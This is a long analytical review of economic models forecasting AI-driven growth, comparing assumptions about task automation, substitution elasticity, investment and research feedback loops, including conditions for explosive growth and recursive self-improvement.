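Critics mostly accept the accounting but object to using it as a forecast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the January model contained little specific to AI. It extrapolated from decades of data and gave no special weight to the last three to five years. The computer-industry scenario partly addresses this by allowing machines to improve much faster than the historical average, but it still extrapolates from past automation.

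Coey also objects to the model's assumption that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. The tasks that hold back output are expensive, so companies have strong reasons to aim their research at them. This is a good objection to how the model describes research, but a weaker one to its forecast, because inventors had the same incentives in the past and the 1.7% automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. Aimed research would raise growth above the forecast only if AI makes it more effective than before, which is plausible but hasn't been measured. GATE has a similar gap, since incentives in the model can affect when AI automates tasks but not the order in which it does so.

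Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows through its own investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ordinary capital can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would make a difference mainly by multiplying faster than other machines. They would relieve a bottleneck only if they could do the work that causes it. More digital programmers, for example, would not relieve a shortage of people to rewire houses. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

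Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will arrive at around the same time. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post cites the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, along with recent progress in robot dexterity. The prediction about robots is the weakest part of this argument, because success at cognitive tasks is only indirect evidence about physical ones.

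### A boom without full automation

Fast growth doesn't require AI to take over every task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* adds a permanent ceiling to Davidson's simulation, limiting the share of tasks that AI can automate. Law or consumer preferences might impose such a ceiling, for example by keeping human judges and doormen. Growth still surges while automation rises towards the ceiling, and falls back later.

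The table shows the results and the largest gain in output that automation could produce at each ceiling. The gains follow from the formula (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)), assuming that capital keeps pace.

| Ceiling on automation | Peak growth per year | Period of double-digit growth | Largest gain, σ = 0.67 (Davidson) | Largest gain, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 8,000-fold | 72-fold |
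| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 1,000-fold | 27-fold |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 125-fold | 10-fold |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 16-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 20% | 6% | none | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |

Double-digit growth lasts for decades only if AI can automate about 90% of tasks or more. If AI can automate only 60%, it lasts ten years. In another version of the model, every task can eventually be automated, but the hardest half require up to a billion times more training compute. Double-digit growth then begins in 2038, 41 years before full automation.

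These results count against the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent a boom. They depend on Davidson's elasticity, but a boom would still be possible with a lower one. With σ at 0.3 and a 90% ceiling on automation, output could still rise 27-fold, enough for 35 years of growth at 10% or seven years at 60%.

The speed of automation matters more. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year, automating 90% of the tasks that people now do would take about 135 years. The same 27-fold gain spread over that period would mean growth of only about 2.5% a year.

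### Elasticity or pace?

GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti's March model in the three assumptions that matter most here. The figure for automation in GATE is again based on an automated share of 30% that rises by five percentage points a year.

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti, slow | Jones and Tonetti, fast | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Remaining tasks automated per year | 1.7% | 4% | 7% |
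| Yearly growth of machine input | about 7% | about 13% | more than 100% |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machine input at the start of the simulation is the capital stock multiplied by its productivity, whereas in GATE machine input is the effective compute used in training.

The two models also define the automated share differently. Jones and Tonetti count all tasks that machines have taken over from people since the mid-twentieth century or earlier, so they start at about 80%. GATE starts at 10% because it counts only part of today's work. The fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year is easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on how many already automated tasks a modeller includes.

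Multiplying that fraction by 1/(1 − σ) gives a rough growth rate for each model. The rate is 2.5% a year with Jones and Tonetti's slow assumptions and 20% with GATE's. Giving the slow scenario GATE's elasticity raises growth to 4.4%, while giving it GATE's pace of automation instead raises growth to 11%. Pace accounts for about 70% of the gap in proportional terms. In the fast scenario, either change alone raises growth from 6% to 11%, so the two assumptions matter about equally at this point.

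Machine input matters mainly through its effect on that pace, since rapid growth in compute becomes rapid automation in GATE.

The historical record is another reason to think pace matters more than elasticity. Tadepalli notes that calibrated models of AI-driven growth usually put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based partly on estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. They also point out that computers' share of income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, despite enormous growth in computing power. That fall fits a σ below 1, but we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.61.

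If GATE's value and an automation rate of 1.7% were both right, automation alone should have made workers over 4% more productive each year since 1950. The actual figure was 2.3%, so people's skills, or the rest of the economy's productivity, would have had to decline by almost 2% a year. More likely, automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated. But a modeller who raises σ and lowers the automation rate to fit the past still gets much the same near-term growth by projecting past trends forward, so a forecast of fast growth has to assume that automation will be faster than it has been.

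Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity, but these calculations don't support that. Yet in the same post, Bayesian Investor traces their disagreement with Jones to how soon robots can do general work, and so to pace. The later draft discussed in the post also lowers the elasticity, σ, to 0.2, but forecasts 13% growth by 2040 in its fast scenario, up from just under 10% in the March draft. The lower elasticity didn't prevent a forecast of faster growth, although other assumptions may have changed too.

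Automation in *GATE* is much faster than it has been in the past. To justify starting at 10%, *GATE* cites an estimate that automation changed the task content of American production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. At GATE's pace of five percentage points a year, AI would automate that much in two years. Epoch describes its evidence for how automation responds to compute as weak. Jones and Tonetti get their curve for the remaining tasks by fitting a formula to four dates between 1950 and 2023.

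Better forecasts of AI capabilities might not resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress. Two forecasters could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 but disagree widely about how quickly firms will hand the remaining tasks over to it.

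## Can investment and feedback be modelled directly?

How quickly firms automate tasks depends partly on how much they spend on chips, equipment and research. An aggregate model can represent that spending without a list of tasks. The data on spending are also better than the data on tasks, because large companies publish their capital spending every quarter but nobody keeps accounts of tasks. If income from better machines funds more machines and more research, and this feedback is strong enough, which tasks firms automate first may hardly matter.

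*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in its innovation-network model. The model links research on software, computing hardware and technology for the rest of the economy. Better software and better chips supply more machine labour to all three, so progress in one speeds up the others. Machine labour also raises output, which pays for more chips and more research, creating a second feedback loop. Tasks appear only as an automation share, f, for each sector.

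### A condition for explosive growth

Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if

f_goods + r_software × f_software + r_hardware × f_hardware + (r_general/α) × f_general > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that machines do, each r measures the returns to research in that sector, and α is labour's share of income. Luk (2025) gives this form in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, a set of conference comments on an earlier draft.

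Machine labour is the number of chips multiplied by their performance and by the efficiency of their software. To see how the formula works, suppose machine labour rises by 1% and machines do 20% of the tasks in hardware research. Hardware research effort then rises by 0.2%. If r_hardware is 5, chip performance eventually rises by 1%, which adds another 1% to machine labour, so this loop can sustain itself without the other loops.

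Software research works the same way. In the production of goods, 1% more machine labour raises output by f_goods% once buildings and other equipment have caught up, and the economy can then buy f_goods% more chips. General research also raises output, and dividing by α accounts for the ordinary capital that the extra output pays for. If these effects together add more than 1% to machine labour, each round is larger than the last.

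The paper's values for β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. Suppose a technology has doubled and researchers want to keep improving it by the same percentage each year. In software they need twice as much research effort as before, in general research more than eight times as much, and in hardware only 15% more. With λ set to 1, r is 1/β, which gives returns of 1, 5 and 0.32. Labour's share is about 0.6. If machines do the same share of tasks in every sector, the condition becomes

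f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) > 1

and growth explodes once f is above about 13%. The next table gives the threshold when machines work only in some sectors, and repeats the calculation with lower returns to hardware research.

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Threshold if r_hardware = 5 | Threshold if r_hardware = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 22% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% |
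| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 39% | 39% |

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the feedback's total strength, so the low thresholds depend mostly on the single value used for hardware. Luk makes this objection, and the second column uses his alternative value of 2. He also asks whether returns measured during decades of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will stay the same.

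### Bottlenecks, definitions and dates

Explosive growth at 13% automation sounds implausible, and the figure depends on the strong assumption that every sector is Cobb-Douglas. Under that assumption, 1% more machine labour always adds f% to research or output, however plentiful machines already are. If σ is below 1 and f stays at 13%, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from adding machines. With GATE's σ of 0.61, even unlimited machine labour would raise research effort by only about 42%. The paper argues that automation may advance fast enough to offset this. But the forecast then depends on the speed of automation, and 13% is no longer a threshold.

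It is also unclear what f should count. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines already did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, yet explosive growth did not follow. The condition makes sense only if f leaves out tasks done by machines such as tractors and looms, and counts those done by machines that improve with chips and software. Even on that definition, hardware research might have passed the 20% threshold long ago, because chip designers have used software to lay out circuits for decades. A defender could reply that only new automation should count, because the measured returns of 5 already include the effects of past automation. That seems right, but the threshold then depends on the date from which a forecaster counts.

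The condition's most important omission is timing. It would be the same whether a round of the loop took a month or a century. To estimate dates, the paper uses a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

The condition helps to explain this result. Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1, which alone would give steady exponential growth. The 5% automation in other sectors adds 0.33, three quarters of it from hardware, and makes growth explosive. This small amount of automation therefore lowers the returns that software research needs for explosive growth from 1 to about 0.67. That strengthens the argument, since estimates of r_software fall on both sides of 1, but doesn't settle it, because some estimates are also below 0.67.

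The six-year estimate is less robust. As a rough check, in the one-line equation for A with returns of 1.33, λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, A becomes infinite after about five years. If the first doubling takes a year instead, this takes about ten years, although the condition hasn't changed. With hardware returns of 2 and a first doubling of six months, it takes about eight. A single equation also doesn't account for companies being able to update software much faster than they can build chip plants, so the real delays could be longer.

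Luk asks how the result fits with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in ten years. The two don't strictly conflict, because an economy can satisfy the condition for an explosion and still gain very little in its first decade. His other objection, that the draft he discussed models only supply, is harder to answer. The draft doesn't explain why firms would choose to innovate, or what happens if people want companionship and care from other people. If demand for such services doesn't fall much as they become relatively more expensive, people will spend a growing share of their income on things AI cannot provide.

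### An automation path set by hand

A forecaster can also use a task model to find the general form of a takeoff and then choose its speed by judgement. The funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) takes this approach in the technical note for an online calculator. The calculator accompanies its blog post *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which is about what poorer countries lose if AI-driven growth reaches them late.

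*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) begins with tasks that differ in how hard they are to automate. As machine costs fall at a steady rate, firms find it worthwhile to automate harder and harder tasks. If most tasks are of medium difficulty, f rises along an S-shaped curve.

To calculate this curve, he would need to know how fast machine costs fall and how difficulty varies across tasks. He declines to estimate either, writing, "I do not think those inputs can be measured well enough". Costs are hard to compare across software, robots and the equipment they need, and task difficulty is even harder to measure. So the calculator keeps the S-shape but lets the user set the length of the transition (15 years by default) and the share of today's human tasks that machines eventually do (100% by default). He holds the 15-year default "loosely", reasoning that AI research and software-heavy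 industries could change within a few years, while factories, power supplies and regulation would take roughly another decade.

The task model still gives one result that needs no data on tasks. Suppose a poorer country faces the same tasks as a rich one, but machines there cost ten times as much relative to labour. If machine costs halve every three years, the poorer country automates each task about ten years later, since 3 × log₂(10) is roughly 10. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't affect this delay, because both countries automate the same tasks in the same order. Historical delays have been similar. Personal computers and the internet reached slow-adopting countries about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively at first. Task difficulty does affect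 the delay if the countries do different kinds of work, and he notes that poorer economies depend more on physical production.

The calculator then needs a rule that turns automation into growth. It starts from growth of 2% a year and ends at 18% when machines do everything. In between, it uses

growth + 5% = 7%^(1−u) × 23%^u

where u is the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over and 5% is the yearly wear on capital. Growth is 4.4% a year when u is a quarter, 7.7% at a half and 12.1% at three quarters.

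This rule gives much slower growth in the early stages than GATE does. When machines have taken over 30% of today's human tasks, the calculator's growth rate is 5%, compared with more than 20% at a similar stage of GATE. Its growth rate depends only on how many tasks machines do, and leaves out the gain from handing over more tasks each year. Latham-Proença derives that gain in an appendix as

yearly rise in f × ln(machine input per automated task / labour per human task)

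If f rises by five points a year and the ratio in brackets is 10, this term adds 11.5 percentage points to growth. He leaves it out because a full calibration would need much more structure, and calls his curve a transparent shortcut. But for most of the transition, the omitted term could be larger than the growth the calculator reports.

This problem also affects the welfare estimates. In the central case, the ten-year delay leaves people in poorer countries with about a fifth of the income they would otherwise have had after 25 years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total welfare loss over those 25 years.

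| Assumption | Central value | Range | Loss as a multiple of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth after full automation | 18% | 10% to 30% | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Length of the transition | 15 years | 30 to 5 years | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Share of human tasks eventually automated | 100% | 50% to 100% | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Delay in poorer countries | 10 years | 5 to 20 years | 0.6 to 1.2 |

### Where the 18% comes from

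The growth rate after full automation is the assumption that changes the answer most at the upper end, and Latham-Proença took it from another model. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study an economy that eventually automates everything people do. From then on, output is proportional to capital plus labour, and growth settles at

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 18% a year

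A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is the household's impatience, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The parameter η measures how much the household dislikes year-to-year changes in its consumption.

This formula doesn't refer to tasks. The 18% depends heavily on saving, because the household in the model chooses to invest 56% of output. If it invested 25%, growth with the same machines would be 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10, or only 2.5% a year. Latham-Proença calls 18% a published benchmark and says that it is neither an empirical estimate nor his precise forecast.

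Tasks determine whether the economy reaches this rate, and when. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power a machine needs for each. The most complex task that machines can do advances exponentially, as in Moore's law, and the distribution of complexity determines how many tasks that advance automates each year. They simulate four cases:

- If complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year and output grows by about 2% a year.
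- If complexity has a limit that machines reach in 20 years, growth rises to 18%, and wages collapse shortly before full automation.
- If machines reach the limit in five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines quickly automate many tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and then begin to recover after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

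In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios, and it separates growth of 2% from growth of 18%. But the paper's results for the Pareto case, where some human tasks always remain, imply that growth also reaches 18% if machines take over at least 9% of the remaining tasks each year. This is the automation-speed condition again, with σ at 0.5 and capital growing by 18%. For a growth forecast, the shape of the distribution matters mainly because it affects how fast tasks are automated.

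The 18% growth rate also leaves out fixed resources and automated research, which two of Korinek and Suh's extensions add. If production also needs minerals or land in fixed supply, output eventually stops growing, even when that input has a weight of only 10%. If machines can do research, growth can instead explode, under a condition much like the network model's but with a single research sector. In the network model, full automation would raise the sum in that condition to about 7.5, far above the threshold of 1, so growth would never settle at 18% or any other constant rate. Two forecasters who agree completely about tasks can therefore disagree about growth after full automation, depending on whether they let technology improve.

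### Three ways to model investment

The simplest way to model investment is with a fixed schedule, such as the set rates of spending growth in Davidson's simulation. A modeller can choose these rates to match company accounts, so near-term forecasts are likely to be reasonable. But the schedule stays the same even if AI turns out to be far more profitable than expected, or not profitable at all.

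Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that the economy saves a fixed share of its output, so a richer economy automatically buys more machines, as in the walk around the innovation network. A fixed share is easy to understand and to compare with history, but it prevents people from saving much more when machines can earn very high returns. In Korinek and Suh's economy, whether people can do so accounts for the entire difference between growth of 2.5% and 18%.

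Korinek and Suh's household, like GATE's planner, chooses investment to maximise welfare over time. This requires new assumptions about preferences. If η were 1 instead of 2 in Korinek and Suh's model, the household would invest 92% of output and growth would be 36%. No country has ever invested close to that share of output, so the preferences are hard to check against experience.

Korinek and Suh prove that, for a wide range of preferences, output before full automation always lies between two limits. The lower limit is output if the economy never adds capital, and the upper limit is output if capital adjusts instantly whenever a new task becomes automatable. With their parameters, f starts at about 61%. Output is between 1.2 and 1.6 times its initial level when f reaches 70%, and between 1.3 and 12 times when f reaches 90%. In the early stages, a forecaster can therefore be quite wrong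 about investment and still get output roughly right, but close to full automation, output depends mostly on investment.

### $25 trillion or $410 billion?

Investment is also one of the few parts of these models that forecasters can already compare with reality. According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that these four companies, the largest American spenders, invested $410 billion in 2025, about one-sixtieth of the planner's figure.

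The comparison is rough, but no reasonable correction removes the gap. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's lower total of $359 billion for the same companies, while the company figures in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* add up to about $416 billion. Some of this money had little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only 72% of its capital spending. The totals also leave out every other company and country. Even if worldwide investment in AI was ten times what the four companies spent, the planner would still have spent six times more.

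Potlogea and Ho say the planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation, so reaching it even a few years sooner is worth an enormous amount. Of the frictions they added, the lower return to research hardly changed first-year investment. Adding investors' uncertainty about automation as well cut it to about 15% of world output, still nearly 40 times what the four companies spent.

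They suggest several other explanations, including expected regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and investors' reluctance to believe that anything so unusual will happen. They also admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. On balance, they treat the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak because it depends on the model being right about the returns to investment, and an error this large in the model's first year is a reason to doubt that it is. The gap also affects GATE's other forecasts. With the default settings, reducing training compute by a factor of 60 would lower f by about 27 points.

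A planner also represents investors poorly because it has no competitors and faces no prices. *GATE* lists this among its limitations and suggests building a version with markets, which would predict wages and interest rates. Interest rates reflect what investors expect, so researchers could test such a model against them years before full automation.

A fixed share of output for AI fails the same comparison in the opposite direction, because AI investment would grow only as fast as the economy, by a few per cent a year. Axios's figures imply that the four companies' capital spending grew by roughly 28% a year over the decade to 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports plans for a 77% increase in 2026. At 77% a year, spending would reach $25 trillion around 2032, but it can't keep growing that fast for long without taking up much of the world economy. A schedule based on company plans is probably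 the best of the three for forecasting the next year or two. For later years, a forecaster needs to explain why investors would keep spending, and none of the models includes a convincing explanation.

### The labour share of the AI supply chain

Another way to avoid forecasting tasks is to measure how much human labour AI needs today. Growth accelerated in the Industrial Revolution, when coal and steam power made production much less dependent on land, and it could accelerate again if AI makes production less dependent on people. That would require AI services to become a large part of the economy and the industries that supply them to need very little labour. Many people track how fast AI revenue grows, but few have seriously studied how much labour the AI supply chain uses.

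To measure labour's share of the chain, an economist would start with a dollar spent on AI services and trace it back through app developers, AI companies, chip designers, chip plants, makers of chip-making machines, construction firms and power stations, adding up the wages paid at each stage. Suppose an AI company spends 20 cents of each dollar on its own staff and 60 cents on suppliers, and that 40% of what suppliers receive ends up as wages, paid either by them or by firms further back. Labour's share is then 20 + 0.4 × 60, or 44 cents in the dollar.

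In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if b, the exponent on all inputs that investment can increase, is above 0.68. In a competitive Cobb-Douglas economy, labour's share is 1 − b. So if the AI supply chain made up the whole economy, growth would accelerate once labour's share fell below 32%. The 44% in the example would be too high for growth to accelerate, though higher returns to research would raise the 32% threshold.

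This test has practical advantages over a forecast of tasks. It concerns the present, so researchers don't have to guess what AI will be able to do in 2035. They can also divide the industries among themselves and combine their results.

But a low labour share can mislead. If a chipmaker with few competitors charges very high prices, profits rise and labour's share falls, even though the chain needs as many people as before. When σ is below 1, labour's share can rise even though the chain needs no more people, because plentiful machines may earn almost nothing. An economist would therefore need to count hours of work as well as wages, and do so every year. How far labour's share could fall would still depend on whether machines can do the remaining jobs, such as wiring a data centre or repairing a chip-making machine.

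## Does dividing AI research into tasks change the forecast of an intelligence explosion?

AI research is a good place to compare aggregate and task models because both can forecast whether progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of chips and human researchers stopped growing. Aggregate models, such as the one Eth and Davidson published with Forethought, assume that AI already does all the research, and predict continued acceleration if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Tadepalli builds a task model in which people always do some of the work. Dividing research into tasks adds a second condition for an explosion, but changes the answer in only 7% of his simulations.

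### More copies or more tasks

In aggregate models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so Tadepalli's model separates two effects of better AI, higher efficiency and greater capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, so raising it is like adding copies of the same researcher. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, called the automation share f. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ% (mu).

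With λ, β and σ as before, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

efficiency returns = λ × η / β

capability returns = λ × μ / [(1 − σ) × β]

The first condition is the familiar one that r is above 1, applied to the supply of AI labour. The second applies the same test to the limit that human tasks place on research. Whenever cumulative research doubles, the most research a company could do with unlimited AI labour must more than double.

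Improving AI's efficiency can't substitute for automating more tasks, or the reverse. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, efficiency gains can't raise the company's research output above that of 10,000 people, because the same 100 researchers still have to do the remaining 10% of the tasks. If efficiency stops improving, the company would have the labour of only 1,100 researchers even if AI learned every remaining task, because the same chips would be spread over more work. In both cases, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

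As in the growth models with bottlenecks, progress can explode without full automation if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. This is an advantage over models that start from full automation, because a forecaster can measure how quickly AI is taking over research now without predicting when it will take over the last task.

### How often the second condition matters

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent growth rates. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and he estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.86 and 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

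Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of the growth to better software and ignores the rest, which came from larger training runs. He estimates from a sample of tasks that METR timed people doing that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the remaining work. These estimates put capability returns at 3.45, far above the threshold.

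All these inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations of them. The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns.

| Efficiency returns above 1? | Capability returns above 1? | Explosion? | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| Yes | No | No | 7% |
| No | Yes | No | 37% |
| No | No | No | 7% |

A forecaster who checked efficiency alone would predict an explosion in 56% of the draws, compared with 49% for the full model. The capability condition therefore overturns one in eight of those predictions. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. (Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are poor.)

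The central estimates help to explain why the tasks matter so little. AI becomes able to do new tasks faster than a fixed stock of chips can supply labour for them, so people and AI eventually form a single pool of labour, as in Restrepo's economy. From then on, progress accelerates if 1.07 times AI's share of the pool is above 1, so AI must supply more than 93% of the labour. Progress would slow down until AI reached that share.

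The acceleration would also be slight. With returns of 1.07, a thousandfold increase in cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of technology by about 60%. With returns of 0.99, the median of the lower return in each draw, the same increase reduces the growth rate by about 7%. Only the first case counts as an explosion, but even after the thousandfold increase, the two growth rates differ by less than a factor of two.

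Tadepalli calculates that a regulator could rule out an explosion in the model by lowering efficiency returns by about 6%, to 1. That would remove the asymptote but make little difference to the pace of progress for a long time, which weakens this policy suggestion.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress, which aggregate models also need, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning either σ or how research time is spread over short and long tasks would remove only 2%.

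### Fifteen long tasks

The finding that capability plays a small role depends on little data. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. He estimates that fraction from the only 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he includes every task longer than one hour, the fraction falls from 60% to 30%.

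The central estimate has surprising implications. Tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the sample. By Tadepalli's formula, AI with a 40-hour horizon could do all but about 4% of AI research. Better software alone would also cut the share of work left to people by about 70% a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's figure of 1.7% for tasks in American business since 1950. AI research may well be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but some research projects last for months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a research direction.

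If each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work and σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, capability returns fall to about 0.8. The tasks left to humans would then be enough to prevent an explosion. Such combinations are rare in the simulation, partly because Tadepalli's range for σ extends to 0.83, but they are not far-fetched.

The model also assumes that task length is the only thing that makes a task hard, that AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that a 1% gain in technology always has the same proportional effect on capability. It still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction can replace one brilliant choice. Tadepalli originally objected to this assumption for research as a whole. He finds it more acceptable for a single task, but admits that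 it rules out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person's.

The efficiency estimate has problems of its own. Tadepalli averages four sources, giving half the weight to the first.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly growth (logarithm) | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
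| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Taken individually, three of the four estimates would put efficiency returns above 1. The fourth comes from a study that examined a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and found that only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. Leaving this estimate out raises the average returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Whether it belongs in the average depends on how AI research works, and dividing the research into tasks doesn't help to answer that question.

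### Measuring the feedback without tasks

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and left tasks out of their model. They argue that nobody knows enough about how human and AI abilities combine in research to write down the right function. They think it is enough to know how strongly research responds when AI gets slightly better, which a company could measure directly. Their model is a diagram of arrows, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI and more capable AI produces better algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

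For the main loop, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which makes the first term 1. From the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, they put the third term at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. For progress to accelerate, those seven points must more than triple research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by more than about 15%.

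No study has measured that response directly. For a rough estimate, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, evidence that AI made engineers more productive was inconclusive. More recently, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

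A feedback loop of this strength could still make AI progress more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback, though not self-sustaining. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to another 56% as large. Together, these gains add up to about 2.3 times the original gain.

The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the work staff do, while research effort includes experiments. If staff accounted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity would raise the total by only about 3% per point.

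But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists think the response has been increasing. If it rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, it would have reached about 17% by the end, slightly above the threshold. If AI only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the final value would be about 9% instead.

The threshold also depends on the rate at which algorithms improve. The table uses four estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and keeps research effort growing threefold a year.

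| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, a response of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The faster rate may partly reflect faster growth in research effort, in which case the threshold would be higher than 7%. The result still depends heavily on the same quantity that accounted for most of Tadepalli's uncertainty. Although the two models treat tasks very differently, better data on algorithmic efficiency would improve both more than almost anything else.

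In a note on METR's website, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What AI companies could publish

A company's budget provides a second estimate of the missing response. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. If AI labour makes up 20% of research spending, for example, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.2% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more ECI point has the same effect as 15% to 30% more AI labour. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, AI labour would then have to make up at least half of the research budget at the high end of that range, and all of it at the low end.

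No AI company publishes this share. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not give its current level.

The economists ask AI companies for several other figures:

- the computing power used to train models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
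- research spending each year, divided among staff, experiments and AI labour
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises research productivity

A company could easily collect some of this by asking its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either input alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the scarcer one is probably a bottleneck.

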